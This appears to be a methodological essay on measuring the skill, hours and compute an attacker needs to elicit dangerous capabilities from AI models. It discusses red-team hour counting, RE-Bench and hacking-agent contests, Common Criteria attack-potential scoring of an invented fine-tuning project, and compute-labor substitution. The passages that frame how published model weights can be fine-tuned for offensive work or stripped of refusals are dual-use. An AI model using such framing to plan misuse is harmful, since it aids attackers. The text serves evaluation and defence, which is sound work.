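Programmers often quote a much larger but misleading figure for differences in skill, that the best are 28 times as fast as the worst. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) traced it to a 1960s experiment in which the slowest of twelve professionals took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6. But the comparison mixed people who worked at a live terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve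 had also written their programs in assembly language, which is more laborious, and without them the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

Even that figure compares the best person with the worst, and this ratio tends to grow with the number of participants because a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow. Prechelt therefore collected working times for 614 people on 61 tasks and compared the typical person in the slower half with the typical person in the faster half. The slower person usually took at most about twice as long, although the ratio was often higher for programming tasks. The ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters was typically two to three.

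*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) makes the same point with another of Prechelt's datasets. The programmers used seven languages, and about 30% of them used Java. Among the Java programmers, the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest. The programmer at the 90th percentile for time taken took 3.7 times as long as the median programmer, and the one at the 75th took 2.55 times as long as the one at the 25th. All three ratios describe the same people, so a claim that experts are "several times faster" is of little use unless it specifies which experts are being compared with whom.

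Prechelt's figures have limits. Many participants recorded their own times, and some finished early by accepting worse work. Times varied unusually little in tasks where people reviewed code for errors. Prechelt suggests that this is because reviewers can stop whenever they like, so skill mostly affects how many errors they find. Elicitation is similar in that an evaluator can always stop, and a weak one ends up with a lower score instead of a longer time. Two red teams that each log 100 hours may therefore have done very unequal work.

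His participants were also mostly computer science students, who have a fairly uniform education. Attackers vary much more, and some will never succeed. Those who fail have no finishing time, and leaving them out of the average makes the group look faster than it is.

### Rules for counting hours

The same number of person-hours can take different amounts of calendar time, even in a simple schedule. Hong and colleagues gave each participant 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 person-hours, spread over eight weeks. That is almost exactly the labor in "one person for four weeks", but it took twice as long. They also forbade participants to study the subject outside the sessions, which made the count of hours unusually accurate. A real attacker would read about the problem in the evenings and might not count that time as work.

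Time spent learning should count as working time whenever the attacker in the profile would have to do that learning. Learning can take up much of a short job. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A log should list learning time separately, because someone who already knows the tools can skip the learning.

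Failed attempts belong in the count as well, although researchers often leave them out. Kwa and colleagues calculated the length of most tasks from successful attempts only, and they acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter, especially the long ones, where fewer than half of the attempts often succeeded. They had a reason for doing so. Some people gave up out of boredom, or because the payment scheme rewarded moving on to another task, and those failures have little bearing on AI systems. An attacker, however, pays for every failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and takes $t_s$ hours when it succeeds and $t_f$ hours when it fails, the expected time up to the first success is

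$$t_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,t_f.$$

Suppose that 40% of attempts succeed, that a success takes six hours, and that people give up on a failure after four. The expected time is 12 hours, twice what the successful attempts alone suggest. (The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance. Someone who learns from failure will do better than this, and someone with a basic misunderstanding will do worse.)

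Hours spent building tools also count, but they should be logged separately, since a scaffold built for one task may be reused for many others. Tools that somebody else built add no hours to the attacker's total, but the log should still name them, because the same result would have taken longer without them.

Waiting time should be counted separately from labor. A training run may last 60 hours but need only two hours of attention to start it, check on it and read the results. The two hours count as labor and the 60 as calendar time. Published figures don't always separate the two. Petrov and Volkov took their human times from the competition platform, which measures from when a participant first opens a challenge to when they submit the answer, including any meals, sleep or work on other challenges in between. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial also worked on several tasks at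 once, so the number of days before someone finished a task is not the time they spent on it.

Recording hours is also better than estimating them. Kwa and colleagues checked a well-known set of programming problems for which annotators had estimated the working times. Four problems rated at under 15 minutes took their contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two they tried that were rated at one to four hours took two to three hours, within the estimate. The annotators had pictured an engineer who already knew the code a little, and this familiarity makes the most difference on small jobs.

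Even an accurate total of person-hours hides how the work was organised. Ten people working for a week and one person working for ten weeks both supply 400 person-hours at 40 hours a week. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a very large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only if the workers can divide up the task and don't need to communicate. Every newcomer has to learn the project, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Let $n$ people work $T$ hours each, of which each spends $L$ hours learning, and let every pair spend $m$ hours talking. The time left for the work itself is

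$$n(T-L) - n(n-1)\,m.$$

Suppose ten people work for one week and one person works alone for ten weeks, a total of 400 hours in each case. If each person needs 20 hours to learn and each pair in the group spends one hour coordinating (both invented values), the group has 110 productive hours and the person working alone has 380. Training runs widen the gap. If each run takes three days and its design depends on the previous result, the person working alone can complete 23 runs in a row, while the group can complete only two. With enough GPUs, the group could start ten runs side by side, but nobody could learn from the first before designing the second.

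This comparison slightly understates what groups can do, because their members can combine different skills and catch each other's mistakes. If a job needs both an ML engineer and a virologist, one person may not be able to do it, however long they work. A budget of "400 person-hours" is incomplete unless it also gives the number of people and the calendar time.

### What do more hours buy?

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is one of the better sources on how experts' results improve with time. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues gave experts eight hours to get the best score they could on one of seven ML engineering tasks, and recorded 71 attempts by 61 people. Two of the tasks closely resemble modifying a model for an attack. In one, experts fine-tuned a small language model into a chatbot. In the other, they wrote prompts and a scaffold to make an older model better at programming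 contests.

After eight hours, 82% of the human experts' attempts had improved on the starting point, but only 24% had matched or beaten METR's own strong solutions. With two hours each, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were slightly ahead. Since the agents also improved with more time, the experts' scores must have risen much more than fourfold between the second hour and the eighth. A red team that stopped after two hours would therefore have seen very little of what its members could do.

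The AI scores are now out of date. When Kwa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it reached the average human score for about eight hours of work in 40% of its runs, while no model from 2024 did so in more than 11%. The human results will also become outdated, though more slowly, because the experts could use the AI tools of 2024.

The RE-Bench results also include a comparison at 32 hours, where the humans scored twice as high as the agents. But each score was the best of several separate attempts, and no expert worked for 32 hours on one task. RE-Bench therefore provides no evidence about how much one person gains from a second day or a fourth week on the same problem.

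By contrast, Petrov and Volkov's results seem to suggest that extra hours bring little improvement. Palisade Research, where they work, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in a competition with 20 hacking challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and another entrant had spent 17. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as did a commercial coding assistant that Palisade had only prompted for the contest.

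The other 483 hours may still have improved the 500-hour agent. With 19 out of 20 challenges solved, the agents' scores had almost no room to differ, and the 500-hour agent did finish higher on the leaderboard, which ranked tied teams by speed. The 17-hour entrant had also built on two existing tools, so its figure leaves out the work of the people who made them. At a second, harder event, which the 17-hour entrant did not enter, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the prompted coding assistant solved 5. Part of this gap arose because Palisade had not set up the assistant to connect to outside machines, as about two thirds of the challenges required.

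Longer elicitation can raise scores substantially where there is more room to improve. Petrov and Volkov cite an earlier project in which their group spent five weeks on elicitation with GPT-4o and reached 92% on a hacking benchmark whose creators had reported success rates of up to 40%. They don't convert the weeks into person-hours. Four people wrote the paper, so the labor could be 200 person-hours if one of them did all the work, or 800 if all four worked on it full-time.

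Professional evaluators often put less time than this into each model. Kwa and colleagues put two to three engineer-weeks into each of the two models they worked on hardest, and describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. Extra hours may not fully explain the difference, since the outside groups may also have had better ideas or later tools.

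Much of the human work can also come after the model has finished. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using them to look for security weaknesses in a copy of its research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods, listed here from least to most human time needed to get started: pointing a commercial coding assistant at the source code, building an agent that probed the system by itself, and having a security researcher direct the model and approve each action.

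Reading the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time overall, because it produced the most alarming reports and AISI's most experienced engineers had to work out which were real. Counting only set-up time would therefore have ranked the methods in the wrong order. The other two methods both found a serious flaw that routine review would probably have missed, and one model found it for less than £150 in usage fees.

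An attacker might need more or fewer hours than AISI's engineers did. The engineers had to sort through the reports because they wanted to fix whatever was wrong, whereas an attacker can stop at the first weakness that works. But the engineers knew the platform well, and a stranger would be slower to recognise a false alarm. AISI reports that model fees for the whole project were less than £1,000, but it does not give the number of hours worked, which at any normal salary must have cost far more.

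### A specimen effort log

Evaluators could answer most of these questions by publishing a short log of who did what. The log would also give the compute used for fine-tuning, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies as one of the details missing from Microsoft's framework.

The log below and all the numbers in it are invented. Two people spend four weeks making a published model better at finding faults in software. One is an ML engineer with four years of experience, who reproduced a known fine-tuning result in seven hours, compared with nine for the typical applicant. The other has worked in software security for eight years and has never trained a model. They start with public training software, a public dataset and a commercial coding assistant.

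| Week | Work | ML engineer (hours) | Security specialist (hours) | Computer running (hours, on four GPUs) | Score afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Released model, before any work | – | – | – | 20 |
| 1 | Learning the training software | 22 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | Building a scaffold | 16 | 2 | 3 | 31 |
| 2 | Collecting and checking training data | 20 | 14 | 0 | 31 |
| 2 | First long training run, which failed | 9 | 0 | 40 | 31 |
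| 3 | Finding the fault, second long run | 15 | 1 | 52 | 39 |
| 3 | Six short runs with other settings, no gain | 18 | 0 | 30 | 39 |
| 4 | Adding data, third long run | 12 | 10 | 56 | 44 |
| 4 | Checking the model's answers by hand | 8 | 13 | 6 | 42 |
| | **Total** | **120** | **40** | **187** | |

The two people worked 160 person-hours in all, the same as "a competent ML engineer with four weeks". But a quarter of the hours came from a security specialist, so the result doesn't tell us what the engineer would have achieved alone. Without the specialist she might have reported a score of 44, because it took his checks to find that the automatic scoring had accepted some wrong answers. (The earlier scores may contain similar errors.)

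If the pair had reported only the work that led to the final model, omitting 22 hours of learning and 27 hours on failed runs, the project would have appeared to take 111 person-hours. According to the log, the score was still rising in the fourth week, which is a reason to doubt that 42 is the highest score the model can reach.

Four people working for one week would also have logged 160 person-hours, but they could not have completed this project in that time. The three long training runs alone took 148 hours, just over six days, and the pair designed each run after seeing the results of the previous one.

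## Can skill and time be put on one scale?

An effort log lists hours and skill separately, but sometimes an evaluator has to compare two attackers who differ in both. Suppose an expert could bring out a dangerous capability in one model in a week, and a beginner could do the same with another model in two months. To decide which model is harder to misuse, the evaluator needs a single scale that combines skill and time.

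The most developed scale of this kind comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Laboratories that test these products rate each attack's "attack potential", a points total for the effort it needs.

### How the Common Criteria score an attack

The scoring table in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has five factors. One is elapsed time, which runs from the search for a weakness to the completed attack.

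| Elapsed time | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 0 |
| Up to one week | 1 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Up to one month | 4 |
| Up to two months | 7 |
| Up to three months | 10 |
| Up to four months | 13 |
| Up to five months | 15 |
| Up to six months | 17 |
| More than six months | 19 |

Expertise has four grades.

| Expertise | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | 0 | No particular expertise |
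| Proficient | 3 | Familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product |
| Expert | 6 | Also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware, the classical attacks, and how to devise new ones |
| Multiple experts | 8 | Expert knowledge of several different fields, for distinct steps of the attack |

The other three factors are knowledge of the product (from 0 points for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets), window of opportunity (0 to 10, depending on how much access the attacker needs) and equipment (0 to 9). Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in this part of the methodology but not the points.

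The total places the attack in a band.

| Total points | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

Before the test, the developer states which band of attacker the product should resist. The evaluator lists possible attacks, scores them on paper, tries them where necessary, and discards those that don't work. The product fails if any remaining attack scores in or below the stated band. For example, if a developer claims resistance to High attackers and an attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product fails and counts as resistant only to Moderate ones.

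IPA, a Japanese technology agency, gives another example in its guide to an earlier version of the scheme. An expert succeeds within two weeks by modifying an attack tool from the internet. The attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment, for a total of 12. A product that only has to resist Basic attackers passes despite this weakness, but one that has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers fails.

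The score counts the attacker's time, which the evaluator may have to estimate. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the method to smartcards. It suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch. If the full attack would take longer, the evaluator can extrapolate from partial results, but has to justify the estimate with measurements rather than a lucky success.

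### The exchange rate hidden in the points

The points imply an exchange rate between skill and time. An attack that takes an expert a week scores 6 + 1 = 7. One that takes a proficient person a month scores 3 + 4 = 7, and one that takes a layman two months scores 0 + 7 = 7. With a 40-hour week and a 160-hour month, the three attackers work 40, 160 and 320 hours. At a score of 7, an expert's hour therefore counts as much as four hours from a proficient person or eight from a layman.

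The rate changes with the length of the job.

| Expert | Proficient person | Layman | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 month | 2 months | 7 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 10 |
| 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 13 |

In the bottom row, an expert's hour is worth only two of a layman's. The difference in months, however, is the same in the last two rows. To see why, let $f(t)$ be the points for time $t$ and $g(e)$ the points for expertise $e$. Attackers 1 and 2 get the same total when

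$$f(t_1)+g(e_1)=f(t_2)+g(e_2).$$

If $f$ rose with the logarithm of time, equal totals would give a fixed ratio between $t_1$ and $t_2$, so an expert would always be the same number of times faster. But between one month and four months, the table follows a straight line, $f(t)=1+3t$, with $t$ in months. Equal totals then give a fixed difference,

$$t_2-t_1=\frac{g(e_1)-g(e_2)}{3}.$$

Each step up in expertise, from layman to proficient or from proficient to expert, is worth 3 points, so the scale treats it as saving one month, whether the job takes an expert one month or two.

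A fixed saving makes sense if a less skilled person spends some time catching up and then works as fast as the expert. That may be about right for a qualified engineer who is new to a codebase, since METR's contractors needed roughly the same extra time on short and longer jobs. It is much less plausible for a layman. The points imply that he could match an expert if he had two extra months, but few people could learn to devise new attacks on a chip that quickly.

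The evaluator scores an attack that succeeded with the people it needed. If a layman's attack on one product and an expert's attack on another both score 7, the scheme treats them as equally demanding, but the layman couldn't necessarily have carried out the expert's attack. The exchange rate implies that time can substitute for skill only when someone uses the total to reason about a different attacker, for example by inferring that a product that withstood laymen for two months would withstand an expert for a week. The methodology gives some support to such inferences, since it notes that the factors can often replace one another to some degree and gives expertise replacing time as an example.

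Other versions of the scheme weigh skill against time differently. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry standards body, describes the smartcard method as drawing heavily on the general one but rating attacks differently. The smartcard method scores a first attack separately from its repetition. For the first attack, an expert gets 5 points and a proficient person 2, while a time between one day and one week gets 2 and more than a month gets 5. An expert who needs most of a week therefore scores 7, and so does a proficient person who needs more than a month. A layman can't reach 7 on these two factors, because the highest score for time is 6.

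### Tasks with a skill floor

Comparing attackers on the same task by their totals assumes that enough time can always make up for missing skill. But some tasks have a skill floor, a level below which a person won't succeed however long they work. If $T(e)$ is the time someone with expertise $e$ needs, $T(e)$ is infinite below the floor, and no finite number of points for time can represent that.

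ENISA's definitions imply a minimum skill level of this kind. A proficient attacker can follow a procedure someone else developed and adjust the settings as a user manual describes. An expert can also invent a procedure or adapt a complex one to a new target. A proficient attacker will therefore fail against a target that requires a new procedure, however long he works, unless he becomes an expert.

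An attacker below the skill floor might still reach it, because people learn. The general methodology states that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire enough expertise. The total time for such an attacker is the time needed to reach the floor plus the time the task takes from there. A skill that takes two years to learn stops an attacker who has four weeks but only delays one who has five years. So a claim that a task has a skill floor should come with a time limit.

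Removing a model's refusals requires little expertise, but training it to be capable in virology probably requires much more. A person without the domain expertise to recognise bad training examples will just produce more of them in 320 hours than in 40.

In the biology trial described earlier, few novices completed the main sequence of tasks in eight weeks. This is a reason not to assume that a layman with two months can do what an expert does in a week. It doesn't prove that there is a minimum level of skill below which more time doesn't help, because the novices worked only about half-time and some might have succeeded with more practice.

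The scheme allows an evaluator to rule out an attack. The general table has an entry for attacks that need more access than the attacker could ever get, and the smartcard table has "not practical" entries for time, knowledge and access. For time, ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit, because a generation of cards stays in use for roughly that long. Neither table has such an entry for expertise. An evaluator who scores only attacks that somebody could carry out doesn't need one, but anyone who uses the total to compare attackers does.

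### Objections to adding the points

The expertise grades are ordinal. They rank an expert above a proficient person and a proficient person above a layman, but they don't measure how far apart the grades are. Assigning them 0, 3 and 6 points assumes that the two steps are equally large. The smartcard version assigns 0, 2 and 5 points for a first attack, which makes the second step 1.5 times as large as the first. Both scales preserve the order of the grades, so the order alone can't show which is right.

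The choice matters because the two tables can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Suppose one attack takes a layman just under three months, another takes an expert three days, and both score zero on the other factors. In the general table, the layman's attack scores 10 and the expert's scores 7, so the layman's attack counts as more demanding and falls in a higher band. In the smartcard table, the order is reversed, with carrying out the attack for the first time scoring 5 for the layman and 7 for the expert. It stays reversed if we add the points for repeating each attack with the same skill and time.

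Adding the points also assumes that each factor contributes the same amount whatever the others are. But Common Criteria notes that attackers with less expertise can usually do less with equipment. A layman with a bespoke instrument gets 7 points for it, as many as an expert would, even if he doesn't know how to use it.

The scheme's methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says that they may need adjusting for other technologies and environments. Evaluators may choose values between those in the table, and may use considerations outside it to justify a different rating. In the smartcard version, the developer can challenge the score before the certification body makes the final decision.

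This seems a reasonable defence of the way laboratories use the points. They compare attacks on similar products and need only a pass or a fail, so a shared convention can be useful even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. But it does little to justify the exchange rate between skill and time, which depends entirely on those numbers. Measuring that rate would require giving the same tasks to people in different expertise grades and recording how long they took and how many never finished.

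Another problem is that a new paper or tool can reduce the expertise an attack needs without any change to the product. Ruiz Gualda (2009) raised this in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* as part of a wider complaint that real attackers are ahead of the laboratories. Under the methodology, evaluators at the lowest levels of testing were not expected to know about attacks from specific conference papers or university theses, but a real attacker can read them. Ruiz Gualda also argued that laboratories have limited resources compared with outside attackers, and that they have the most difficulty keeping up when anyone can obtain the product. Anyone can likewise obtain an AI model whose weights are published.

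The current methodology keeps the lower expectation for the two lowest levels of testing, but at the higher levels evaluators must also search conference papers and theses. It also says evaluators may need to search public sources to keep their knowledge up to date. ENISA counts being able to carry out newly published attacks as part of expertise, and says its equipment tables will need revising as computing power grows and tools get cheaper. These rules keep new scores closer to current practice but don't update old ones, so a score needs a date, as does the starting point in an attacker profile.

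### Scoring a fine-tuning project

The invented project in the effort log above, in which an ML engineer and a security specialist spent four weeks improving a published model, is a convenient test of how much of this applies to AI.

| Factor | Reason for the score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Four weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Specialist rated as expert, engineer as proficient | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Published weights and public documentation | 0 |
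| Window of opportunity | The pair run the model themselves, with no risk of detection | 0 |
| Equipment | Four GPUs that anyone could rent | 0 |
| **Total** | Enhanced-Basic | **10** |

The expertise score is the most doubtful. The engineer followed published methods, so "proficient" seems fair, and the scheme normally counts only the higher of two grades. The pair therefore gets the same 6 points for expertise as the specialist would get alone, although he has never trained a model and probably couldn't have done the project without her. If the engineer also counts as an expert, the pair is graded "multiple experts" and the attack's total is 12. If both people are proficient, the total is 7 and the attack's rating drops to Basic.

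The definitions carry over rather well. In machine learning, too, there is a difference between running a published fine-tuning recipe and inventing a method when the recipes fail. The factors for knowledge and opportunity score zero here because the weights are public, but they would matter for a model available only through a paid service. If the company could detect the project and the pair needed four weeks of access, the window of opportunity would be "moderate" and add 4 points.

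The table has no separate entry for compute. The project's four GPUs ran for 187 hours, or 748 GPU-hours, and the table records them only as "standard" equipment. The methodology gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example of specialised equipment, so a few hundred GPUs would perhaps score 4 points, and ten thousand might score 7 as bespoke equipment because of their cost. Going from four GPUs to ten thousand would then add as many points as going from one day to two months. ENISA grades equipment mainly by its purchase price, with limits at €10,000 and €200,000, and lists a high-end GPU card as standard. Neither method counts how long the attacker runs the hardware.

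Using more GPUs can even lower the score. If they allowed the pair to finish within two weeks, the points for time would fall from 4 to 2. If the evaluator still rated the hardware as standard, the total would fall to 8 and the attack would become Basic, even if the pair used as many GPU-hours and paid as much as before.

The score also leaves out the number of people. Several proficient people still count as "proficient", so ten of them working for one week score 3 + 1 = 4, while one working for ten weeks scores 3 + 10 = 13. Both supply 400 person-hours, and the scores differ only because of elapsed time.

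The method also needs a definite goal. A Common Criteria attack either breaks a security requirement or doesn't, but the pair raised a test score from 20 to 42. An evaluator would have to choose the level that counts as dangerous before scoring the effort, and calculate a separate total for each level. A version for AI models would also need separate rows for ML expertise and domain expertise, and a row for the amount of compute.

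### Money at market wages

Money is an obvious alternative because it can cover compute as well as labor. If person $i$ works $h_i$ hours at a market wage of $w_i$, the attacker uses $G$ GPU-hours at a price of $p$ each, and everything else costs $D$, the total cost is

$$C=\sum_i w_i h_i+pG+D.$$

Suppose experts earn $150 an hour, proficient people $60 and laymen $20, and a GPU-hour costs $2 (all invented figures). The fine-tuning project costs $14,696, made up of $7,200 for the engineer's 120 hours, $6,000 for the specialist's 40 hours and $1,496 for compute. Using ten times as much compute would add $13,464 but might not change the points.

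At those wages, an expert's week costs $6,000, a proficient person's month $9,600 and a layman's two months $6,400. The Common Criteria give all three the same score. For all three to cost the same, experts would have to earn four times as much as proficient people and eight times as much as laymen.

Wages are a weak common scale for skill and time because they measure what employers will pay for a person, which may have little to do with how well that person can modify a model for an attack. ML salaries could double in a year without engineers becoming any better at fine-tuning. Some attackers can't hire openly and others work for nothing, so the market price of the labor is not what it costs them.

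A total in wages also doesn't show the minimum skill a task requires. The $6,400 pays for 320 hours from a layman, but if the task needs an expert, those hours may achieve nothing.

### Expert-equivalent hours

The other alternative is to weight each person's hours by how fast they work compared with an expert. If person $i$ takes $t_i$ hours on a standard task that takes an expert $t_E$ hours, the number of expert-equivalent hours is

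$$H=\sum_i \frac{t_E}{t_i}\,h_i.$$

This is one way to define the "quality-weighted" effort that Shah and colleagues mention. Suppose a proficient person takes 2.5 times as long as an expert on the standard task, and a layman takes 20 times as long. The three attackers who tie in the Common Criteria then have quite different amounts of quality-weighted effort.

| Attacker | Hours worked | Common Criteria points | Cost at invented wages | Expert-equivalent hours at invented speeds |
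|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, one week | 40 | 7 | $6,000 | 40 |
| Proficient person, one month | 160 | 7 | $9,600 | 64 |
| Layman, two months | 320 | 7 | $6,400 | 16 |

Because the weights come from measured performance, they are better evidence of skill than wages are, but they depend heavily on the task. An engineer might need 80 minutes to learn an unfamiliar codebase and then work as fast as an expert. On a test that takes the expert 20 minutes, she needs 100, so her weight is 0.2 and 160 hours of her work count as 32 expert hours. On a project that takes the expert 160 hours, she needs just over 161, so her weight should be about 0.99. The test gives the wrong weight for the project because it is so much shorter.

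One person may also need different weights for different kinds of work. A layman can watch a training run nearly as well as an expert but may be unable to write a single usable training example. A person who never finishes the standard task gets a weight of zero, so the measure can detect a minimum skill requirement, but only if the task includes the part of the work that has one. Otherwise, the formula will count twenty laymen as equal to one expert, even on a project that none of the laymen could finish.

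Expert-equivalent hours are the better measure for comparing two teams that do the same kind of work and are both above the skill floor, provided the standard task is long enough. Money is better when the attackers buy different amounts of compute, or when one hires people and the other buys a finished tool. With either measure, the evaluator should also state the minimum ML and domain expertise the task needs, because neither total shows whether an attacker has it.

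## How far can compute replace skilled labor?

A total in money treats labor hours and GPU-hours as interchangeable at market prices. At the invented prices used above, $60 for an hour of proficient work and $2 for a GPU-hour, an attacker can replace one hour of labor with 30 GPU-hours without changing the total. But the attacker may get less far with the model, because the extra compute can't always do what the person would have done.

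### How labor and compute interact

Compute can sometimes replace skilled labor. In the effort log above, the ML engineer spent 18 hours on six short training runs with different settings. A program could have tried those settings and sixty others overnight without her. Repeated sampling also uses compute in place of labor. If a model solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred, without anyone improving the model or its prompt.

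But a person or a program has to recognize which attempts succeeded. A program can check whether code passes its tests with almost no human labor. If a person has to spend six minutes reading each answer, a hundred attempts take ten hours to read, so the extra sampling adds labor. The benefit also varies by model, and extra sampling made only a small difference when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss.

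Other work requires skilled labor as well as compute, because someone has to design the training task, prepare the data and find out why a run failed. The first long run in the effort log used 160 GPU-hours on four GPUs and produced no gain, and it would probably have failed on forty GPUs too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes compute that runs AI workers, which can take over human research tasks, from compute for experiments, which may be of little use without researchers. A budget in GPU-hours counts both kinds of compute together.

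Labor can also save compute when someone finds a method that reaches the same score with less training. METR (2026) roughly estimated the cost of this labor using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. According to The Decoder, most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

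At that rate, the work pays for itself only if the training it speeds up costs more than $240,000. Compute for the invented fine-tuning project cost $1,496, so a 1% saving would be worth $15. A beginner's code would improve much faster, since contestants had already found most of the easy savings, but a small project still has little reason to spend days reducing its compute use.

### A formula for substitution

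Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function, which gives the output $Y$ from labor $L$ and compute $C$:

$$Y=\left[aL^r+(1-a)C^r\right]^{1/r}.$$

Here $Y$ is the progress made on the model, $a$ is the weight on labor (between 0 and 1), and $r$ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-r)$. It is roughly the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer raises the ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When the elasticity is 1, $r$ is zero and the formula becomes $Y=L^aC^{1-a}$.

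Suppose $a=0.5$, a unit of labor is 1.6 person-hours, and a unit of compute is 20 GPU-hours. An attacker with 160 person-hours and 2,000 GPU-hours then has $L=C=100$, and $Y$ is also 100. This table shows how much compute keeps $Y$ at 100 as labor changes.

| Labor | Compute needed at elasticity 2 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34 | 50 | 67 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
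| 50 | 167 | 200 | No finite amount |
| 25 | 225 | 400 | No finite amount |
| 0 | 400 | No finite amount | No finite amount |

Take the row where labor is halved. At elasticity 2, $r$ is 0.5, so the attacker needs $0.5\sqrt{50}+0.5\sqrt{C}=10$, which gives 167 units of compute, or about 3,340 GPU-hours. At elasticity 1, the attacker needs $\sqrt{50C}=100$, which gives 200 units. At elasticity 0.5, $r$ is −1 and the formula becomes

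$$\frac{1}{Y}=\frac{0.5}{L}+\frac{0.5}{C}.$$

With $L=50$, the labor term alone is 0.01, which equals $1/Y$ when $Y$ is 100. $Y$ could therefore reach 100 only if the compute term were zero. Adding compute shrinks that term but never eliminates it, so $Y$ approaches 100 without reaching it.

The bottom row shows a weakness of the formula. At elasticity 2, the formula allows 400 units of compute to do the whole job without human labor, but someone at least has to choose the goal and start the machines. A constant elasticity may be reasonably accurate for small changes to an actual project's mix of labor and compute but wrong at the extremes.

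### Budgets that cap only one input

Some proposed rules limit compute but not labor. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have covered models fine-tuned within a specified amount of compute, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. The next table shows the effect of capping compute at 100 units while the attacker adds labor.

| Labor | Output at elasticity 2 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 0.5 |
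|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 146 | 141 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 433 | 316 | 182 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 200 |

The two inputs have equal weights here, so the numbers are the same if labor stays at 100 and compute grows. The table therefore also applies to a budget such as "a competent engineer with four weeks", which specifies labor but not compute. If the elasticity is 1 or more, capping one input sets no upper limit on what an attacker can achieve by adding more of the other.

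When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, adding more of one input can raise output only up to a limit, but that limit can be too high to be useful. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with $r=-0.2$, an elasticity of about 0.83. With compute fixed, unlimited labor would then speed up progress in AI software by a factor of about 30. But with equal weights, ten times the labor multiplies output by 2.8, compared with 3.2 at elasticity 1. The limit would therefore make little difference to an evaluator worried about an attacker with ten times the staff.

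### Evidence from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for research at AI companies to learn whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

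Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from what the companies bought. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. They estimate an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) from the size of this response, so compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments run at close to the size of the company's best model, instead of raw compute. Each such experiment needs more compute as the best models grow, so its cost rose faster than wages even though compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

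The second estimate is weakly supported. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that is the input they are trying to study, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once the regression controls for training compute, the estimate depends only on how the number of employees varied with prices.

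The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but at values below 1, such as 0.89, a fixed supply of compute would eventually limit progress. An evaluator can't use the estimates to rule out any column in the tables above.

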